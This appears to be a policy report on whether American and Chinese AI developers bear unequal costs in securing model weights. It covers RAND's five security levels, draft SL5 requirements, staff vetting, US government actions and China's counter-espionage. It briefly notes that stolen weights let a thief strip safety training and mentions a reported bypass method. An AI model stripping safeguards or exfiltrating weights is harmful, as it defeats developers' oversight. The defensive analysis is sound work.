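# Do American and Chinese AI developers bear unequal costs in protecting their model weights?

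## What has to be protected, and what counts as a burden?

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns in training. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and DeepSeek, contains billions of them, and they determine how it turns a question into an answer. The weights are stored in computer files, and anyone who copies those files and has enough computing power can run the model without its developer's help or consent.

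Most developers of frontier models (the most capable models of their time) work in the United States or China, and they have reason to fear theft by spies, criminals and their own employees. Protection costs money and slows research. This burden has become part of a wider dispute in Washington about competition with China. Some people fear that new duties on American companies will let Chinese companies catch up. Others fear that Chinese spies will take whatever American companies fail to protect.

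### Why a copy is worth so much

A developer first chooses a model's architecture, the structure that organises the numbers called weights. Training then feeds the model huge quantities of text and other data and adjusts the weights step by step until the model's outputs fit the data. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organisation RAND (2024) studied how to protect the weights, drawing on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. RAND focused on the weights because they are the product of everything expensive in making a model: computing power, data and improvements in method. It cited estimates that training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

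A thief avoids that expense. According to RAND, someone with stolen weights needs only the model's architecture and the computing power to run it. RAND put the cost of that computing power in 2024 at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The architecture is a much smaller piece of information that many employees know, and an attacker may be able to work it out from the weights.

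A copied weight file performs exactly as the original does, so the owner still has the model but loses exclusive use of it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), describes a stolen weight file as an "immediate, deployable capability" because the thief can run the model, adapt it and profit from it with no further research. The report contrasts weights with algorithmic insights, which are training or design methods that make models better or cheaper. Stolen weights lose value as newer models appear, while a stolen insight can improve many later models if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to apply it.

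Theft also ends the developer's control over how people use the model. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, pointed out that whoever holds the weights can remove the developer's safety training. The developer also cannot recall the file. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly; the press reports it cites concern a Meta model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024.

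Frontier weights take up terabytes, which helps the defender a little because an unusual transfer is easier to notice than a leaked memo. But paying customers expect the model to be online at all hours, so a company that serves them cannot just keep the weights on computers with no network connection.

### Closed and open-weight models

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells access through an app or a programming interface, so customers can use the model but never receive its weights. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, usually without the training data or code.

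Developers decide whether to publish their weights mostly for commercial reasons, and those that publish have less to steal. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* explains that any company with servers can host a model whose weights are public, and that competition among hosts pushes the price of using it toward the cost of the computing. The leading American laboratories keep even their older models closed, partly because they fear distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. Most leading Chinese developers publish their best models, according to 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation. It estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, though a smaller user base must account for some of that gap.

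RAND notes that securing particular copies of a model has no value once the developer has published it. Thieves can therefore steal an open-weight developer's weights only during the secrecy period, when the weights are valuable but unpublished. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reported that the Beijing company Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3 to users on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights on 27 July. The secrecy period would then be those eleven days plus the time Moonshot held the finished model before releasing it. A closed model has no planned publication date, and its weights stay worth stealing until better ones are easy to get.

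### RAND's five security levels

How secure model weights are depends on who is trying to steal them, so RAND's 2024 report graded protection by the kind of attacker it should stop. The field now commonly uses the report's scale, which runs from SL1 to SL5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted the definitions in 2026, with a rough measure of the people, time and money behind each kind of attack.

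| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough scale of one such operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack targets at random | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts of moderate effort | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders such as disgruntled employees | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; an insider has fewer resources but far better access |
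| SL4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups | 100 specialists, one year, up to $10 million, with state support |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, years of work, up to $1 billion, with state infrastructure built over decades |

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. Protection against insiders starts at SL3, so a company that has reached only SL2 remains exposed to its own staff. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, but an SL5 system only "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of them. RAND judged in 2024 that no one could yet achieve SL5.

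RAND graded operations rather than countries, so City Journal's *On AI More Understanding Less Regulation* slightly oversimplifies when it matches SL3 to cybercriminals, SL4 to North Korea and SL5 to China. A leading cyber power can mount more than a hundred SL4-type operations a year but reserves the SL5 type for a handful of targets. Whether an American developer needs SL5 against China therefore depends on how high a priority it is for China, and the same is true of a Chinese developer and the American agencies.

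The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. People who disagree about which measures are necessary will also disagree about how much the higher levels cost.

RAND's analysis mostly concerns a foreign state that tries to copy the weights in secret, but it adds that developers will have a "significantly harder time" in countries whose intelligence services have a history of running cyber or physical operations on their own soil. The same equipment could therefore protect a company less well in one country than in another.

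### What protection costs, and who pays

A developer's security burden is the full cost of protecting its model weights, whoever bears it. The obvious part is the money spent on guards, specialised hardware, security engineers and outside testers. RAND found that cost and effort rise significantly from one security level to the next.

Lost speed may matter more in a field where models age within months. According to RAND, developers must sacrifice significantly more productivity and convenience from SL4 upward than at the lower levels. Restricting access to the weights slows work because every researcher who loses access has to use a restricted interface or wait for a colleague. Some of RAND's experts insisted that a company must limit authorised access to a few dozen people at most, while others called this unnecessary or unworkable. RAND thought that better interfaces could recover much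 of the lost productivity.

Security measures also restrict staff. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues built a parallel five-step scale for algorithmic insights, and its fourth step includes strict rules on international travel, a duty to report certain relationships and remote work only from approved locations. These measures protect what staff know more than files on servers, and the researchers expect protecting insights to strain daily work more than protecting weights does. Security requirements also make hiring harder. Thiergart, who co-leads a cross-industry group that wants to make SL5 available to American laboratories, said that these companies depend heavily on technical staff who are not US citizens and that the government's clearance process is too slow for them.

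Forgone business is the hardest cost to estimate. It includes customers a company turns away and products it never launches because they would expose the weights. Thiergart listed as an open question whether a developer at SL5 could keep serving its model to customers at all.

The burden of protecting model weights can fall on companies, the state and employees. It falls first on the company, which spends money and loses time. The state can cover some of the spending. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, wants Washington to treat security spending as a "strategic co-investment", and Thiergart suggested cheaper electricity for companies that reach a given security level. But subsidies cannot restore lost research time. Employees miss conferences, face closer surveillance and have fewer career choices, and these burdens do not appear in any company's accounts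 unless employees demand higher wages in return.

### Four ways for a burden to be unequal

The claim that one country's developers carry a heavier burden can mean four things. They may have more to lose, because their weights are worth more or stay secret for longer. They may be more likely to be attacked. The same protection may cost them more, because they lack trusted suppliers, experienced staff or a safe environment in their home country. Or they may have to pay a larger share of their security costs themselves, with less help from the state.

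An invented case shows how these can differ. Alder sells access to a closed model and would lose $10 billion if a thief copied the weights. Birch publishes each model a month after finishing it and would lose $1 billion. Without extra protection, the yearly chance of a successful theft is 10 per cent for Alder and 5 per cent for Birch. The same level of security costs $400 million a year for Alder and $600 million for Birch. Alder pays the full amount itself, while Birch's government pays $500 million of Birch's bill and in return forbids its engineers to travel abroad.

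Birch has less at stake than Alder, faces a lower risk and pays less itself, yet its protection costs more and its engineers have lost a freedom that Alder's keep. The arithmetic also shows why security budgets are a poor guide to burden. Alder's expected loss from theft is $1 billion a year (10 per cent of $10 billion), so protection at $400 million is worth buying if it works. Birch's expected loss is $50 million, which would not justify even its own $100 million share of the cost. Without government pressure, Birch would buy no protection, and an outsider who read its accounts would conclude that it bore no burden. If its government insists on the protection anyway, Birch pays for something it would not have chosen.

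### Two positions in the American debate

One camp in Washington holds that duties on American companies slow them down while their Chinese rivals face no such duties. RealClearPolicy's *Congress Missed Chance to Keep America Ahead in AI* (July 2025) criticized Congress for not passing a moratorium on state AI laws and warned that overregulation would hand the future to Beijing. In Fox Business' *China closes gap in AI model development*, a speaker who wants prudent rules also warns that "we could hobble ourselves with excessive regulation". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a scholarly account of this reasoning, describes how safeguards came to look like threats to "American technological leadership".

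David Sacks, an investor and formerly President Trump's "AI czar", made the best-known version of the argument in June 2026. He said that an "FDA for AI", an agency that would approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, could lose America the race. Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* quotes his reason: "We're only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts." After Kimi K3 was released in July, he complained about bans on new data centres and the push for federal agencies to approve models before release. Axios reported him adding that other countries "won't play by our rules if we bog ourselves down". AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* similarly argues that licensing reduces innovation, and that Anthropic dealt with the dangers of its Mythos model without any government mandate. By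 September 2026, Trump himself was saying that strong regulation would help China, according to Business Standard's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026).

The objections here are to licensing, approval before release, state laws and limits on data centres. Sacks did not say that guarding weights would make America lose its lead, and in the June interview he described Mythos as "at the level of a cyber weapon". His remark about months supports a case against security duties only if those duties would make American companies lose a meaningful part of the lead, and if Chinese companies would lose less time to their own security.

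Several critics dispute the first of those additions. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety rules would affect the race so little that even the direction of the effect is uncertain. A forum post, *Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation*, points out that a rule doesn't slow developers who already do what it requires. That applies to the lower security levels, since Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that most frontier developers may already have the basic measures in place, but not to SL4 and SL5, where the substantial costs begin. The post also lists security standards among the tools for slowing foreign progress. Unlike most regulation, they may delay both an American company and a rival who hoped to copy it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that a deliberate American slowdown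 would also slow Chinese developers, because they benefit in several ways, including theft of weights, from following close behind American ones.

The other camp argues that the United States can keep its lead only by protecting it. Arnold, a political scientist writing in the national-security magazine War on the Rocks, quotes a description of American laboratories as "the security equivalent of swiss cheese" from an April 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI. He argues that secure data centres and supply chains take years to build while models improve in months, so a government that waits for proof of danger will act too late. He would leave low-risk models alone and reserve military-grade security, with vetted staff and audited data centres, for the most dangerous ones. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, from the Institute for AI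 Policy and Strategy, states most directly that the American advantage "hinges on" the ability to protect breakthroughs from theft and sabotage. It focuses on the models that companies use internally before any release.

RAND researchers supply much of this camp's evidence but are more reserved than its advocates. The 2024 report called for immediate investment well beyond what companies were on course to spend. But it also said that the levels alone do not determine how much security a developer should have, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also decline to judge whether the higher levels are worth the cost.

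The deregulation and security camps agree more than their slogans suggest. The City Journal article argues for less regulation, but also that the government should impose strict cybersecurity standards on the laboratories with the most powerful models. Thiergart, who favours stronger security, warned that the extreme separation of information usual in secret American programmes would bring "prohibitive productivity costs".

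Much of the remaining dispute is about quantities. Suppose that the United States leads by eight months, that strict security would shorten that lead by one month, and that a theft would erase it entirely (an exaggeration, since a thief does not learn from the weights how to build the next model). If security reduces the chance of theft to 10 per cent, the expected lead is 7 × 0.9, or 6.3 months. Without security and with a 30 per cent chance of theft, it is 8 × 0.7, or 5.6 months, and the second camp is right. If the chance of theft without security is only 15 per cent, the expected lead without it is 6.8 months, which favours the first camp. The two options break even when that chance is about 21 per cent. Nobody outside the intelligence services can estimate the true chance with confidence because, as RAND points out, publicly known attacks are only a subset of those that happen.

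That calculation leaves out any time that Chinese developers lose to security. If they also lost a month, the lead would stay at eight months and the first camp's objection would no longer hold. It is doubtful that Chinese companies are free from regulatory burdens in general. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes how China created many regulatory hurdles for generative AI from 2023. Some companies moved to industrial applications instead, but the leading ones still went on to compete with their American peers. However, those hurdles were conditions for offering a generative AI service, and a company can meet them without protecting its weights.

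## What does protecting weights ask of American developers, and who pays?

American developers pay for most of their own security. The largest public contribution under discussion is a proposal by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, for government-owned secure data centres. The government's most drastic intervention so far, a June 2026 order, restricted who could use two models but did not help guard their weights.

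The cost depends on the level of protection. In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force, the cross-industry group that Thiergart co-leads, released the first draft of a standard for the highest level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on the requirements that companies must plan for years ahead, such as those for buildings and chips. The draft and the measures RAND listed in 2024 indicate where the costs would arise.

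### What SL4 and SL5 require

An SL5 developer has to isolate its weights from the outside world. RAND would keep them on a completely separate network except when the model is serving customers. Thiergart and colleagues go further and allow no external connection to the entire SL5 network, where a company trains models and uses them internally. Within that network, small "weight enclaves" hold the weights and every machine that reads them directly. Customers cannot reach the network, so a company would presumably have to serve them from elsewhere, with models that need less protection. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft for a laboratory that is close to automating its own research and whose best model is worth more for research than as a product.

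Isolation costs money because the company must supply the closed network with its own copies of the tools and data that researchers otherwise reach online. The limits on training may be a greater burden. Each enclave has to fit in a single facility, and any transfer above the enclave's data limit must travel on encrypted physical media. A company that trains one model across several distant sites could no longer send large updates between them over a network. Thiergart and colleagues concede that such training may be infeasible. They offer one speculative alternative, in which the sites exchange updates once a day on physical media.

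The enclaves also need narrow interfaces. At SL3, authorised staff work with the weights only through software that makes copying harder. SL4 adds hardware limits on the rate of output, so an intruder who takes over the software still cannot remove them. These limits work because the weights are so large. If a model's weights take up two terabytes and the hardware lets out 100 kilobytes a second, a thief who captured the entire connection would need about 230 days to copy them. The same connection can carry roughly 20,000 tokens of text a second, enough for about a thousand people to read answers at once.

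A company that sells its model to the public might need to send out a million tokens, or about 4.5 megabytes, every second. At that rate, an attacker could copy out the whole file in five days. A limit that a research laboratory would hardly notice could therefore seriously harm a consumer business. RAND's experts argued heatedly about this measure. Some thought it extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others called it ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. Some of them may have had different businesses in mind. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs a company needs. They suggest saving capacity by removing the model's intermediate reasoning before its answers leave the enclave.

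The rules on code would probably slow researchers down more. Nobody may write and run programs interactively inside an enclave, because each program must first pass testing and receive a cryptographic signature. Ordinary experiments can run elsewhere on the closed network with fewer checks, but fine-tuning and mechanistic interpretability (the study of the computations inside a model) require direct access to the weights. A researcher in these fields who now changes a line of code and reruns an experiment within minutes would have to wait for approval.

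Hardware protection, by contrast, is slow and expensive to develop but should disrupt daily work less. Weights must be unencrypted while a chip computes with them, which makes the chip a target. Thiergart and colleagues want AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run models, to decrypt data only inside the chip, hide it from the host computer and resist tampering. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly on the value of this approach, known as confidential computing, although it was not ready for production in mid-2024. Commercial chips still fall short of SL5's requirements. They are not designed to withstand physical attack, and on Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, for example, memory isolation depends on the host's processor. Chip makers have to build such features into the design before manufacture, so a developer that asks too late must wait for a later generation. The makers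 would bear the initial expense and presumably recover it through their prices.

Buildings are another large expense. The servers and every office from which staff access them must be in "Red Zones", rooms that meet the American government's specifications for handling intelligence secrets. The rooms cannot have windows unless safety codes require them. Staff enter through interlocking doors, leave their phones outside, and cannot make video calls. Server racks in the enclaves need shielding that reduces electromagnetic emissions by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. A company may build a Red Zone in a city such as San Francisco and link it to a distant data centre over encrypted lines. This partly addresses Thiergart's 2025 concern that leading engineers would not want to move to the desert to work beside the servers.

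Supply-chain checks add work to every purchase. RAND's SL4 measures include an audit of the source code of all hardware, and at SL5 a developer may use only components it makes itself or buys from an extremely reliable source. Thiergart and colleagues add inspections for counterfeits, tests on a sample of accelerators before acceptance, and two encryption devices from different manufacturers on every line between facilities. Software is harder to check because, as IFP notes, a leading laboratory's codebase can run to billions of lines. Researchers would notice the checks most when they need outside data. Every dataset has to wait in a separate staging area until automated screening has cleared it, and people review anything the screening flags. Nobody yet knows how to detect malicious data reliably, so it is uncertain how much protection some of this delay would provide.

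RAND also calls for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. At SL5, security takes strong priority over keeping the system running. Engineers are not allowed to connect an outside device to the isolated network even to repair a critical fault, so developers must accept longer outages.

### How long it would take and how much it would cost

RAND estimated only that some SL5 measures "may require years to implement". The Task Force wants laboratories to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to put SL5 into effect within six months of deciding to. IFP proposes a national effort over two to three years. In May 2025, Thiergart thought the work had to happen within one or two years and was already about three years late. These targets come from people who want SL5, and none comes with an engineering schedule that would show whether it is realistic.

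Much of the time needed to reach SL5 goes into buildings and chips, so a developer that starts only when it needs SL5 will be too late. According to IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, companies are building AI data centres at an unprecedented rate. Thiergart and colleagues warn that nobody can add features with long lead times to a site at short notice. IFP is somewhat more hopeful and proposes that the government study which existing facilities are suitable for conversion. If few are, data centres that open in 2026 will be poorly suited to protecting the weights that developers hold in 2029.

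There appears to be no published estimate of what SL5 would cost a developer in total. The nearest figure is IFP's "tens of billions" for full-scale government-owned SL5 data centres. It covers building whole facilities, so it is little help in estimating how much more a secure data centre costs than an ordinary one. That extra cost is the security burden, and it could be a small or a large part of the sum.

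The cost of delay is easier to estimate. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that opening an illustrative 100-megawatt American data centre one year late costs more than $500 million over the centre's life, or more than 5 per cent of its value. That is about $42 million a month, so a three-month delay at a one-gigawatt site would cost about $1.25 billion if the loss grows in proportion to size. Carnegie's model covers delays from permits and grid connections, but waiting for shielding or inspections delays opening in the same way.

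RAND's 2026 study of algorithmic insights reports that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer whose methods are one month behind needs about 9 per cent more computing power to get the same result (2^(1/8) ≈ 1.09). Slowing research by a month would therefore add roughly $18 million to the cost of a $200 million training run.

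This sum is small compared with the cost of a delayed data centre, but it applies only if the developer can buy the extra computing power. It also excludes the loss of customers who switch to a rival in the meantime, and the value of the national lead over China that opponents of regulation worry about losing. The sum could be too high in one respect, because some of the improvement comes from published research, which a company's own security rules do not slow.

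### Which attackers the laboratories claim to stop

In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most American laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, that a few advanced ones might have begun on SL4, and that others were much further behind. Some researchers still kept weights on their own laptops. The estimate is more than a year old and based on her dealings with the companies, and she stressed that no public source confirms these levels.

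The companies' published commitments are similarly limited. Under Anthropic's policy, the "AI Safety Level 3" protections it activated in May 2025 were meant to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and most other attackers, but not sophisticated insiders or states that target the company specifically. Anthropic also said it had begun limiting the bandwidth of traffic leaving the systems that hold its weights. A company with many paying customers can therefore adopt some version of the output limit, although a preliminary software control is much weaker than a hardware limit.

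IFP found that the other companies had committed to less. Google DeepMind planned only SL2, which does not cover organised criminals or insiders, for models that substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. OpenAI did not commit to any concrete security measure, even for models that make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. IFP's essay dates from 2025, and both companies may have changed their policies since. Google may also protect its weights much better than it has promised to, but outsiders cannot verify protection that a company never describes, and the company can drop that protection without breaking a commitment.

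The security chiefs seem to take the higher levels seriously. Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief for contributing to the draft standard, although this does not mean that either man endorses all of it. But Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), who consulted more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields for *AI Security Priorities*, concluded that the world's AI developers, governments and large businesses had yet to adopt systematic security practices.

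IFP gives two reasons why companies spend less on security than the public interest requires. First, a company bears only part of the harm from a theft or a sabotaged model. For example, a flaw that a foreign state plants for use in wartime does not reduce the company's profits in peacetime. Second, a company that spends heavily on security falls behind competitors that do not. Requiring every American company to meet the same standard would weaken the second reason, because none could gain on the others by neglecting security, but it would not stop a Chinese competitor from gaining ground.

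American developers therefore don't yet bear most of the heaviest costs of weight security. In 2026, they pay for measures around SL2 and SL3. People who argue that strict weight security would make America lose its lead are describing a level of protection that no laboratory is known to have.

### Vetting and foreign staff

Technical safeguards cannot fully protect the weights, because some people must have access to them. Thiergart and colleagues sort every position in a company into one of five sensitivity levels, based on what the position gives access to.

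| Sensitivity level | Main obligations |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Standard confidentiality agreement; consent to monitoring; periodic criminal-record checks |
| 3 | Duty to report foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| 4 | Interviews with the employee and with referees; notice of travel; acceptance that critical operations need two people |
| 5 | Special rules for custodians of the weights; intensive monitoring; restrictions after leaving the company |

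Each level adds obligations to those of the level below, and the company repeats its checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Only level 5 staff may enter a Red Zone without an escort. Everyone else, including level 4 staff, must stay with a level 5 colleague throughout, and two authorised people must be in the zone at all times. If a company promotes too few people to level 5, those it does promote will spend much of their time escorting others.

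Private vetting has limits that more spending cannot remove. The draft includes a disclosure form modelled on the one used for government clearances, but a company may check the answers only against sources legally open to private firms. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that this is enough against a leading intelligence service and ask whether the government will have to take part. Government involvement would bring back the slow clearances that Thiergart complained of.

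A screening programme also burdens honest employees. Suppose a laboratory has 2,000 staff, including two spies, and its checks catch 80 per cent of spies but wrongly flag 5 per cent of everyone else. On average, it would flag about 100 innocent people and fewer than two spies. If only 50 people needed the strictest check, the same error rate would mean wrongly flagging two or three. This is a strong argument for better interfaces, which reduce the number of people a company must vet.

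Any rule based on nationality would hit American laboratories hard. The best-known figure comes from the *Global AI Talent Tracker* of MacroPolo, a think tank that studied China's economy. It counted researchers with papers accepted in 2022 by NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. Of those working at American institutions, 38 per cent had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than had earned it in the United States. The data include universities as well as companies, and record where people studied, not their citizenship. They also predate the laboratories' rapid hiring of the past few years, so they are only a rough guide to who has access to frontier models in 2026.

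Figures for individual companies are weaker still. Thiergart said in 2025 that perhaps 70 per cent of the technical staff at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, appeared to be East Asian, but she called this an informal number based on her own assessment. Many of these people may be American citizens. Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*, a Wall Street Journal article from October 2026, reports without giving numbers that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all employ many foreign nationals. It adds that several Trump administration officials consider employing Chinese nationals a security weakness.

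Google and OpenAI had already stepped up their vetting of staff and applicants by 2024, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Saxena's *Google, OpenAI Scrutinise Staff Amid Fear of China Spying*. The investment firm Sequoia Capital was urging its portfolio companies to do the same, and firms such as Strider Technologies were selling screening services that flag people for closer examination. One security analyst told the Financial Times that ties to certain countries can make people vulnerable to pressure even if they wish their employer no harm. That may be true, but screening on that basis will burden people for having relatives abroad.

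By October 2026 the laboratories were training ordinary staff in counter-espionage. According to unnamed sources cited by the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI warned employees about strangers who strike up conversations at playgrounds, eavesdroppers in cafes and agents who offer sex or romance. It told them to avoid wearing the company's logo outside the office, to use privacy screens when travelling and to wipe whiteboards. Employees at Anthropic and Google received similar warnings. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed only that the company has a security team with experience of insider risk and related fields.

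These precautions cost little money, and most of them protect ideas rather than weights. Weights take up terabytes, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that an algorithmic insight can escape in a brief conversation or a glance at a screen. They list 44 ways an attacker might obtain one. Any employee who understands the work could leak it, so protecting ideas affects nearly everyone on the technical staff, whereas a company can restrict access to the weights to a few dozen custodians.

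The same month, federal prosecutors charged an OpenAI employee, the Saudi national Abdulrahman Alfozan, with trying to secretly record conversations. The Justice Department alleges that he planted a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. NDTV's *Sex, Spies and Silicon Valley* reports that he faces up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. His lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character" and noted that prosecutors have charged him only under a federal recording law and have not accused him of stealing trade secrets or acting for a foreign state.

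The case does not concern weights, and prosecutors have not yet proved the allegation. If it is true, though, screening that concentrated on Chinese nationals would have missed him. In a separate case, which also concerned documents, a former Google engineer was found guilty in January 2026 of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets and giving them to China.

### What Washington supplies and what it asks for

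The Trump administration's *America's AI Action Plan* of July 2025 told the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security, the intelligence agencies and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing body) to help leading developers protect their work from hackers and insiders. It also called for new technical standards for high-security data centres serving the military and the intelligence agencies. The plan appropriated no money and left companies to pay for protecting their own commercial systems.

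In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, Congress directed the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI systems it buys, covering insider threats, supply chains, theft and other risks. Contractors would have to comply, but could try to pass some of the expense on to taxpayers through higher prices. The provision does not apply to developers that sell nothing to the Pentagon.

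Some of the most valuable public help would cost the government little, because it would consist of giving companies access to security equipment that the government already has and they cannot buy. Thiergart and colleagues give two examples. The National Security Agency (NSA) certifies encryption devices to a higher standard than the one in the SL5 draft, and the Trusted Foundry programme supplies secure chips, but only the government and its contractors can obtain either.

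IFP's proposal for a national security sprint goes much further. Members of the team behind RAND's 2024 report wrote it, and they want the White House to coordinate the work across the government:

- The NSA would give laboratories its methods for auditing software, and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA would develop ways to replace insecure code.
- CAISI or the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, would maintain test sites where specialists try to break into AI hardware.
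- CISA and the Pentagon's vetting agency would design faster screening for AI staff, possibly with changes to employment law. The rules for nuclear plants provide a precedent.
- The NSA, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command would stage realistic attacks on important AI systems every quarter.
- The Pentagon or the Energy Department would first build small secure data centres that run models but do not train them, and then full-scale ones in partnership with industry.

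Taxpayers would pay for most of this. The government would own the large data centres, and public-private partnerships would run them, as they run the Energy Department's national laboratories. Companies would still have to fix the weaknesses found in the mock attacks and adapt their software to the secure sites. IFP argues that preparing these tools does not in itself slow AI progress, because nobody has to use them yet. That is true during the years of preparation, but once a company moves its best model into such a facility, even one built with public money, its researchers will have to work with the closed networks and signed code of SL5.

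Gekker and colleagues make a more general case for public money. The experts they consulted ranked public-private partnerships sixth among priorities in AI security, and the paper recommends public investment in measures that no company can justify commercially. Three of its twelve authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to laboratories and governments and, as the paper discloses, may profit if governments adopt the recommendations. Independent reviewers examined the paper with that conflict in mind. The recommendation for public investment is also consistent with IFP's point about externalities, which does not depend on who makes it.

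Governments could also compensate developers by helping them open data centres sooner. Thiergart suggested exempting developers from some building regulations if they reach a given security level, alongside the cheaper power mentioned earlier. Carnegie's estimates imply that the exemption might be worth more than the cheaper power. In its model, how soon a data centre starts operating matters much more than energy prices or tax incentives. Getting a permit six months sooner would be worth over $250 million to the owner of a 100-megawatt site and would cost the Treasury very little, but the exemption might harm neighbours and the local environment.

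### The June 2026 access order

On 12 June 2026, the US government sent Anthropic a directive about its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order suspended all access by foreign nationals in the United States or abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had used its export-control powers, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive goods and technology to other countries.

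Anthropic disabled both models for every customer that evening because it saw no other way to be sure of complying. Its other models remained available. The company had released Fable widely only that week, and had limited access to the more capable Mythos because of fears about cyberattacks. Anthropic said the letter did not explain the security concern in detail. It understood that the government believed it had learned of a bypass method, so the government apparently issued the order because of how people might use the models, not because anyone had stolen their weights.

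Anthropic accepted that the government should have the power to stop unsafe releases but objected to the procedure. It told the press that such a power should rest on a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts, and that this order did not. Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns* contrasted the order with an executive order Trump had signed ten days earlier, which set up voluntary federal vetting of the most advanced models for up to a month before release.

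The order affected more than the foreign users it named. Anthropic lost sales of its newest products, and American customers lost access to models they were legally free to use. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that a business might also have to keep a controlled model out of internal tools and automated systems that foreign staff can reach. Under American law, giving a foreign national access to controlled technology can count as an export even if the person never leaves the country. The firm expected the same compliance problems with any future model that the government considers a security concern. Companies and their customers pay for this compliance.

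The rule on employees could be the most damaging part for a laboratory, because researchers cannot easily test, repair or improve a model they are not allowed to use. The SL5 draft also restricts staff heavily, but it bases the restrictions on each person's access and vetting results. A foreign engineer who passes the checks can keep working under the draft, whereas the June order shut out every foreign national, however thoroughly Anthropic had vetted them. A lasting rule like the order's would force a company to replace many of its specialists or divide its research teams by citizenship, and American insiders would still have access to the weights.

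## What security does the Chinese state supply to its AI developers, and what does it demand?

China's government supplies its AI developers with counter-intelligence and frequent warnings about spies. There is little public evidence that it guards private laboratories or pays them to guard themselves. Chinese law places security duties on companies, which meet them at their own expense, and officials can also influence who invests in a company and what it publishes. Only part of what people often call "state support" lowers a developer's security burden.

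### Spy-catching, warnings and subsidies

Most of the protection comes from the Ministry of State Security (MSS), which spies abroad and hunts foreign spies at home. The government created it in 1983, partly because it feared infiltration as China opened to foreign business. Greitens (2025) explains in *Counter-Espionage and State Security* that the ministry has kept this domestic focus, although foreigners know it mostly for its hacking. She cites an estimate of 800,000 staff, which the historian Calder Walton attributes to an anonymous FBI official.

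AI developers benefit from this work without paying for it. The ministry's surveillance inside China appears to focus on foreign nationals and people from Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macao, and citizens can report suspected spies through a government website. A foreign agency trying to recruit an engineer is probably more likely to be discovered in Hangzhou than in San Francisco. Developers benefit less against intrusions over the internet, which can succeed without anyone entering China.

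The ministry also publishes warnings, such as its announcement on 17 May 2026 that foreign intelligence agencies were targeting core technology and sensitive data in AI, semiconductors, rare earths and other strategic industries. According to a Taiwanese news report, UDN's *陸國安部示警境外滲透竊密加劇 點名稀土、AI是主目標*, the ministry complained that some organisations that handle secrets still thought of secrecy as locking up paper documents, and that some skipped security steps to save time. It called the heads of government bodies, companies and other institutions the "first responsible persons" for secrecy, so companies receive advice about the threat, but their managers are accountable for the result.

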